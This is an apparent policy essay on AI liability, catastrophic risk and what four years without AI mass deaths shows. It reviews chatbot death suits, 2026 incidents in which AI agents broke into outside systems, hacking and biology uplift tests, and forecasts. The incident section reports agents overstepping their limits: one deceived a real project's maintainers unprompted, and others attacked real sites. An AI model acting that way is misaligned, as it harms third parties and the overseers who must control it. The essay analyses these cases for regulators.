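The main reason for doubt is that causation is hard to establish. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used ChatGPT and it had no effect on any of them, about 14,000 users would still die by suicide each year, and some would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If ChatGPT raised these users' suicide rate by 1 percent, it would cause 140 deaths a year. National statistics would not reveal an increase that small, or a decrease of the same size if ChatGPT prevented suicides.

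Individual cases can provide better evidence, because the transcripts record what ChatGPT told each person. The epilepsy case may be the easiest to prove. If the transcript contains the schedule, the woman followed it, and doctors testify that it was dangerous, there will be little doubt about what killed her. The parties could still argue over whether OpenAI was careless and how much responsibility she bore for following the advice.

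### Agents that broke into outside systems

The incidents of 2026 leave less doubt about causation, since investigators could trace what the agents did. Their losses were mostly small or unknown.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

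The Hugging Face breach followed in July. OpenAI later wrote that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, had not been involved. Weil's account of the breach includes no estimate of its cost.

Two more incidents happened within days, both during tests by outside evaluators. On July 28 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, was measuring hacking ability when an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and tried to deceive the people who ran it. The institute had not told it to deceive anyone, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. On July 29 the security company Irregular was testing OpenAI's models in what it thought was a sealed environment. A configuration error gave the models internet access, and they broke into a real website that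 they wrongly treated as part of the test, CyberScoop reported.

| Incident | Who was running the agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, during a test | Unauthorized access; Weil gives no figure |
| Software project, July 28 | AI Security Institute, during a test | None, according to the institute |
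| Website, July 29 | Irregular, during a test | Unauthorized access, including use of the site's credentials |

It is hard to justify large financial guarantees with losses this small. Whether the incidents count as near misses depends on how easily they could have become much worse. Weil is right that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures as the Hugging Face breach, but to do lasting damage to a country, an agent would also have to get past many more defenses, avoid being shut down, and have some reason to continue.

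Test conditions are the best reason to discount the two evaluators' incidents. The AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off Anthropic's classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. The public cannot buy the model in that form. The agent used a connection that the institute had given it, so this was not an escape. OpenAI explained that evaluators leave the connection open so that agents can find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The tasks were very hard, and setup errors sometimes led agents to conclude that they had no legitimate way to succeed.

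These conditions don't fully explain the agent's behaviour. Civil Service World reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions to complete the task properly. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked as often as before, although newer Claude models attacked less. The Irregular incident is weaker evidence of dangerous intentions, because models that think they are attacking a dummy website may be doing what their testers asked.

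The incidents also show that, in practice, it can be unclear who should pay extra damages for a near miss. Suppose the software project's volunteers had spent $10,000 worth of time cleaning up. The agent met three of Hanson's eight conditions, because it acted on its own, could do many kinds of task and deceived people. With the values in the earlier example, his formula would set the damages at about $40 million. But a government institute was running the agent and had removed the safeguards, so the developer could reasonably argue that the institute should pay.

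The number of known incidents is probably an undercount, because it depends heavily on companies reporting their own failures. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, a new federal task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", Eastland reported. The task force threatened unspecified consequences. Australia did not learn about the breach of its own health portal for three months, which suggests that other governments may not know about every breach either.

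### Tests of hacking ability

The strongest evidence of a dangerous ability comes from a test that the AI Security Institute published on December 1, 2026. The test used a new cyber range, a simulated network that testers attack for practice. The institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but this one, called Zero Energy, represents a well-defended company and has no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

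The institute tested three OpenAI models without human help.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Models have improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed even the institute's small, weakly defended range until April. The institute's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

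GPT-6.2 Astra beat this range in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that it can do so reliably. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of that result. It is much less certain how well the range represents a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might well notice an intruder within 15 hours.

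The absence of safeguards can't explain the improvement, because the AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Safeguards also offer less protection in the long run than they do today, because open-weight models may eventually match closed ones. The institute regards the delay before that happens as time for defenders to prepare.

The low cost also lets an attacker try many times. At $168 an attempt, $1 million would pay for about 5,950 attempts. If an attacker had a version of the model without safeguards, and real companies stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts, about six would still succeed. The test does not measure how much damage those six would do. An intruder can do less damage in a bakery's network than in a power company's, and some of the most important industrial equipment is not connected to office computers.

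In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found a similar trend on real software and hardware, but with clearer limits. The two models had the following success rates.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular is one of OpenAI's testing partners, which is a reason to prefer the British figures where the two differ. Here the results are mostly consistent, since both show a large improvement between the same two models.

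OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the most serious level in its safety policy. A model reaches this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and said the results supported the rating. The rating also makes regulation more likely, which gives OpenAI a reason not to exaggerate its models' abilities, even if doing so could impress customers.

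### Tests of help with biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model's help improves what people can do. The best study of uplift in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

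Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, though even that difference was not quite statistically significant.

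So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is strong evidence against a fivefold improvement, but not against a modest one.

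The same kind of help made a large difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons, none involving laboratory work. With AI, their average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The paper's reported figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. On one virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it.

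Answering questions about laboratory work is evidently different from being able to do it. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's researchers noted that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. People in the trial had access to o3, yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading instructions.

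The best reason not to rely on the null result is that the trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The trial also studied beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A person planning an attack might also be more determined than a paid volunteer. On the other hand, the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, so their task was easier than a real attempt in those respects.

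Developers' own trials are difficult to interpret. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was small, covered one virus, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Comparing a new model only with one already on the market is also a problem, because each release can look safe if it is only slightly more helpful than the last, while the total danger keeps growing. If each of five releases made success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, the fifth would make it 3.7 times as likely as it had been at the start.

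### Forecasts of catastrophe

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert estimated a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The two groups' estimates remained far apart after months of exchanging arguments.

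Forecasts about biology are more specific. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but it already had by the time the study appeared.

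The laboratory trial weakens the link between test scores and danger on which that estimate depends. Before they knew the results, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the people with AI would complete the main sequence, compared with 12 percent of the others. Both predictions were too high, and the trial did not find the expected difference between the groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought that even if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Their estimates of that chance moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, which could reflect learning or only a tendency to move toward the group.

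Forecasters have underestimated what AI models can do on a computer, though they have overestimated how much models help beginners in a laboratory. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. A legislator who adopted the forecasters' figures would probably put too little weight on the risk of cyberattacks and, at least for 2025 models, too much on the risk from amateur biologists.

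### Ordinary liability and catastrophic risk

The death suits bear mainly on ordinary liability, because they involve identifiable victims, a commercial product and losses that a large developer can pay. If 100 families each won $10 million, the total would be $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the cash Anthropic had on hand when it applied to sell shares. Victories in every case would give legislatures a good reason to settle whether a chatbot is a product and to require developers to keep their logs, but they would not show that such a developer needs to post a $10 billion bond. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a better argument for requiring insurance, though only a modest policy for companies too small to meet most frontier thresholds.

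The lawsuits provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because encouraging a despairing person and shutting down a power grid require different abilities. A developer could fix the first problem without progress on the second. At most, the cases suggest that companies release models whose behavior they can't fully predict.

The agent incidents matter for both questions. Existing law can deal with a breach that costs a website a few thousand dollars, provided someone decides whether the developer or the tester should pay. For larger risks, the incidents provide evidence of how agents behave when nobody expects them to attack outsiders, which a capability test cannot provide. Zero Energy showed that a model could break into a well-defended network, and the July incidents showed that agents sometimes attack targets they should leave alone. An insurer or regulator would want to know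 both findings, but it would be wrong to combine them into a probability of disaster because they involved different models under artificial conditions.

Capability tests and forecasts bear almost entirely on catastrophic risk, because neither records an actual injury that someone could sue over. The evidence about hacking is now much stronger than the evidence about biology. In the hacking test, a model completed the whole task by itself, while in the laboratory study nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Cyberattacks would mainly cause financial losses, and an epidemic could kill far more people than most of them, so legislators have much weaker evidence about the deadlier danger.

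## What the absence of mass deaths does and does not show

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Hundreds of millions of people have since used it and its rivals, and no AI model has caused an epidemic, a deadly blackout or any other accident on that scale. Opponents of special rules can reasonably cite this record, which comes from ordinary use rather than a laboratory or a survey. How strongly it supports their case depends on which harms haven't occurred, and on how likely four years without them would have been if the danger were real.

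### Three meanings of "AI has killed no one"

Taken literally, the claim that AI has not contributed to any death is false. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents and found well over 30 fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars, most of them Teslas. Whether the car's Autopilot was on is unclear in many of these accidents, so not all of the deaths can be attributed to AI. Tuovinen also found two suicides in which people suspected a chatbot's influence, and families have filed many more lawsuits since.

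The claim could instead mean that no court has attributed a death to AI. That appears to be true of chatbots so far, but not of AI in general. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit her while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone.

The most defensible meaning of "no mass deaths" is that AI has caused no mass-casualty event, such as one with at least 100 deaths, the number in the ARCH Act. War makes even this hard to judge. In Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026), Matthew Petti blamed governments, because militaries use AI software for surveillance and targeting. Tuovinen found about 15 incidents involving military robots or other military AI, but in almost all of them a person decided to attack. Israel's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza is harder to assess,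 because it is hard to separate the software's role in the civilian deaths from the role of the people who chose how to fight.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that outside war no accident or crime involving a frontier model is known to have killed 100 people. This still matters because the proposed financial rules are mainly about events of that kind.

### Who makes the argument

Prominent opponents of regulation rarely argue from the absence of deaths alone, but several writers have come close. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written after the release of GPT-5, suggested that people who feared AI might be changing their minds because of "the lack of ill effects over the past year", despite a constant stream of new models. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, wrote that there had been "one big incident in July, and no big ones since", and credited closer supervision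 by AI companies. *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)* (2026), a blog post, argued that "the small number of deaths" linked to language models could not compare with the widespread unhappiness of children at school.

Put formally, the argument against special rules would be:

1. Capable AI models have been in wide use for four years.
2. They have caused no mass-casualty event.
3. If they were dangerous enough to justify special rules, they would probably have caused one by now.
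4. So they are not dangerous enough to justify special rules.

The first two premises are close enough to the truth, so the argument depends on the third. One reason to believe it is that most dangers become visible gradually. Robin Hanson, who later proposed the formula for near-miss damages, made this case in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought people should usually wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form" before working on them, and according to AI Impacts, he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that there are limits on how quickly new AI methods become products and spread through the economy.

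If AI harms grew gradually, legislators would have time to react, but that doesn't mean they should look only for deaths. AI agents broke into outside systems this summer, which is arguably the sort of sign Hanson had in mind.

### The rule of three

Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty event is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* if it would have produced such a quiet record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that survives this test is the solution of

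(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05,

which is about 0.53. At 95 percent confidence, then, four quiet years can't exclude a yearly risk as high as 53 percent.

For longer records there is a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and when *p* is small the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3. If 300 patients take a new drug and none has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be one in 100. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article with the apt title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

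The shortcut is too crude for four years, for which it gives 75 percent. The table uses the exact formula.

| Years without an event | Highest yearly risk not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The one year without mass deaths in the Freethink essay therefore rules out almost no level of yearly risk. Ruling out a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster from the record alone would take about 300 years without a disaster, with the technology unchanged.

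An annual risk of 53 percent would have produced four years without mass deaths only one time in 20, so 53 percent is the point at which the record by itself becomes strong evidence against a risk. The calculation doesn't make a risk that high likely. Hardly anyone believes in one, and the risks people argue about are far lower.

People have had a vast number of conversations with AI models, and none has led to a mass killing. Counting those conversations instead of years gives the same upper limit on next year's risk. Suppose there were a trillion a year, or 4 trillion over the four years. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 3 disasters per 4 trillion conversations. At that rate, another trillion next year would bring an average of 0.75 disasters, or about a 53 percent chance of at least one. If people used AI twice as much next year, the upper limit on that chance would rise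 to 78 percent.

### How much four quiet years should change people's minds

A risk that the record can't exclude may still have become less believable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of silence if there is danger ÷ chance of silence if there is none).

Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI carries no risk of a mass-casualty event and that it carries a 20 percent risk each year. Four years without such an event were certain if there was no risk, but had a probability of only 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, if the annual risk was 20 percent. After those four years, the probability that the 20 percent risk is real falls from 50 percent to 0.41/(1 + 0.41), or about 29 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other risks.

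| Yearly risk, if there is danger | Chance of four quiet years | Belief in the danger, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 41% | 29% |
| 5% | 81% | 45% |
| 1% | 96% | 49% |

Four years without a disaster is good evidence against predictions that one would happen almost immediately. It is hardly any evidence against an estimate of 1 percent a year, because at that rate four years would probably pass without a disaster anyway. A risk of 1 percent a year is still serious, since it adds up to a 26 percent chance of at least one disaster in 30 years, and it could easily justify a cheap measure under the threshold formula described earlier.

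Even some very pessimistic forecasts are consistent with the absence of mass deaths so far. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. A one-in-four chance spread evenly over 25 years would be about 1.1 percent a year, leaving a more than 95 percent chance of getting through the first four years.

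Inferring a risk of catastrophe from a single death would be just as wrong. As noted earlier, deaths like the suicide of a 14-year-old provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, although a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* argued that the flaws behind that suicide could cause a "civilizational-level catastrophe".

### Old years and new models

All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same, which is probably their weakest assumption. A chatbot from 2022 could not break into a well-defended network, so the fact that it never did is not evidence that a model with that ability is safe. In the British hacking test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where its predecessor had always failed, so the relevant record for that danger covers only months.

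Suppose the yearly risk was 1 percent at first and doubled each year, to 2, 4 and then 8 percent. The chance of four quiet years would be

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.86.

Four years without mass deaths would be only weak evidence against a risk that starts at 1 percent a year and doubles annually. Someone who began with even odds between this hypothesis and no risk would still give it a 46 percent probability after those four years. If the hypothesis were true, the risk in the fifth year would be 16 percent. When a risk grows this quickly, the record looks reassuring until shortly before the risk becomes severe.

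Whether models will keep improving therefore matters more than how many years have passed. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists occasions on which Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted that AI would get much better. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did that easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Alexander accepts that improvement has to level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason to think it will do so at a safe point. Better models could also be safer, for instance if they became better at refusing criminals, so the risk need not rise with ability. But the years in which weaker models did no harm can't establish that.

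Casper and colleagues compare AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine missions safely before it broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Nine successes could not have ruled out a 28 percent chance of disaster on the tenth flight. More useful evidence came from engineers, who had found damage to the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. The night before the launch, some of them warned that cold weather would make the damage worse. Managers had a chance of finding the problem if they studied the damaged seals, but not if they looked only at whether earlier flights had ended in disaster.

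### Disasters that leave no witnesses

The absence of mass deaths is also poor evidence about the risk of human extinction, because nobody could observe a record that included extinction. If the yearly risk since 2022 had been 90 percent, anyone alive to check would still find that extinction had not happened. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. On their view, survivors see the same record whether the risk was high or low. Someone who began with even odds between no risk of extinction and a 20 percent yearly risk should therefore still give the two even odds after surviving four years.

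Not everyone accepts this reasoning. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe any other outcome, but surely has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, people who survive for a long time have some reason to think that the danger was small.

The dispute matters less for financial rules than for philosophy. The effect applies only to disasters that kill nearly everyone who might have noticed them, and no insurance policy or bond would pay anyone after an extinction. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave many witnesses, so the fact that none has happened is ordinary evidence about the risk, with the usual limits.

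### What makes the record more reassuring

The absence of mass deaths despite wide use is evidence that AI models have not made mass murder easy. Suppose 10,000 people wanted to use a chatbot to kill many others, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year. Attacks would have averaged about one a year, and the chance of four years without one would be about 2 percent. So either very few such people exist, or the models available to them have not helped much. This fits the laboratory trial described earlier, in which nearly all the beginners failed with or without AI.

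Warnings that did not come true are also evidence. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, told a Senate forum in 2023 that warnings of extinction were science fiction, and he said so again this September (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). The same week, David Sacks complained that the public had seen "this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*).

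The more definite a false alarm was, the more it should reduce our trust in the people who raised it. But many of the best-known warnings gave no date, or a date that has not arrived. Pinker mocks *AI 2027* because 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote. That forecast, published in April 2025, did give 2027 as its most likely year, but in the scenario he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so reaching 2027 without mass deaths will not refute it.

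Safeguards may also have prevented mass deaths. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that block such requests, and close the accounts of people who persist. If these measures prevented a disaster, the absence of mass deaths isn't evidence that the models' underlying abilities are harmless. It is also little evidence about the safety of copies without safeguards, such as open-weight models that someone has modified to remove them.

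Gyges attributes the calm since July to companies watching their agents more closely after the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but four months is too short a time to confirm it. Even without better supervision, if big incidents happened about once a year on average, there would be a 72 percent chance of four months without one. Some incidents also take months to become public, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal did. Gyges still wants people to watch AI as they watch airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. American law also requires airlines and nuclear plant owners to carry liability insurance.

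### Waiting for victims

A legislature could wait to require insurance or testing until a model has killed many people. The moral objection to waiting is that, if the danger is real, people who never agreed to this would have to die to provide the evidence for the rule. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI companies, expects AI to cause deaths and thinks that letting the companies police themselves is not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

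In 1937, no federal law required American drug companies to check whether a drug was poisonous before selling it. That year, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and added raspberry flavor. The company checked the mixture's taste, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

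The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" meant that a product contained alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", it would have broken no federal law. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In this case, many people died because Congress hesitated for five years, and the delay saved very little, since a few cheap tests on animals would have revealed the poison.

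Deaths don't guarantee a quick response either. According to Female Invest's *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, smoking has stayed legal and killed hundreds of millions of people since British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer. A legislature that waits for the evidence before acting may find that the industry has grown too powerful to regulate.

Existing law allows some action before anyone is hurt. President Trump, in a post quoted in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), wrote that the government could find wrongdoing with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". A suit for damages requires someone who has already been hurt. But Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, noted that officials can already charge companies for releasing dangerous or unvetted products, and the commission's statute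 covers unfair practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. Lind favors existing law, with some changes, mainly because AI is a tool with many uses, and that argument does not depend on the absence of deaths.

### Lives lost to delay

Opponents of early rules also argue on moral grounds that delay kills people. If a model would help doctors catch cancers they now miss, some patients will die while regulators wait for more tests. Tuovinen cites a paper that applies this argument to fairness. A medical system that works well for most patients but poorly for a minority might save many lives, and withholding it until it works equally well for everyone would let some patients die who could have lived.

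Suppose a new model would prevent 20,000 deaths a year. Delaying its release by three months would mean 5,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the delay allowed extra testing that made an accident that would kill a million people less likely, it would save lives overall only if it reduced the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. A one-week delay would mean about 385 deaths, so it would need to reduce the chance by only about 0.04 percentage points. An insurance requirement might not delay the release at all if the developer could easily buy the cover.

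The size of the loss also depends on which systems the rule restricts. A program that only reads X-rays can't break into a power company, so a rule for frontier models could exempt it. A general-purpose model may have both medical benefits and dangerous abilities. The developer could sometimes release such a model to hospitals first, which would save most of the lives with much less risk.

Whether a regulator caused a death or failed to prevent it may matter for deciding whom to blame, but it shouldn't matter much to a legislature choosing between policies, since the patient dies either way. Some people think that a death from delay should count for less, because the disease killed the patient and the regulator only failed to help. Others reply that a government that forbids a willing company to supply a treatment has done more than fail to help. In practice, officials are likely to give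 too little weight to lives lost to delay, because nobody can identify the patients whom an earlier release would have saved, whereas the victims of an accident are known and have lawyers.

Early genetic engineering raised fears of a harm that never occurred. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that moved genes between species, because an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer or an untreatable infection. Researchers resumed most of the work after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict safety rules for its grantees in 1976. No epidemic followed, and the NIH began to relax the rules within three years.

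The precautions were relaxed partly because no disaster had occurred and partly because scientists had tested the danger directly. For example, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The precautions slowed some laboratories, and in hindsight many were unnecessary, but they didn't stop the field. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.
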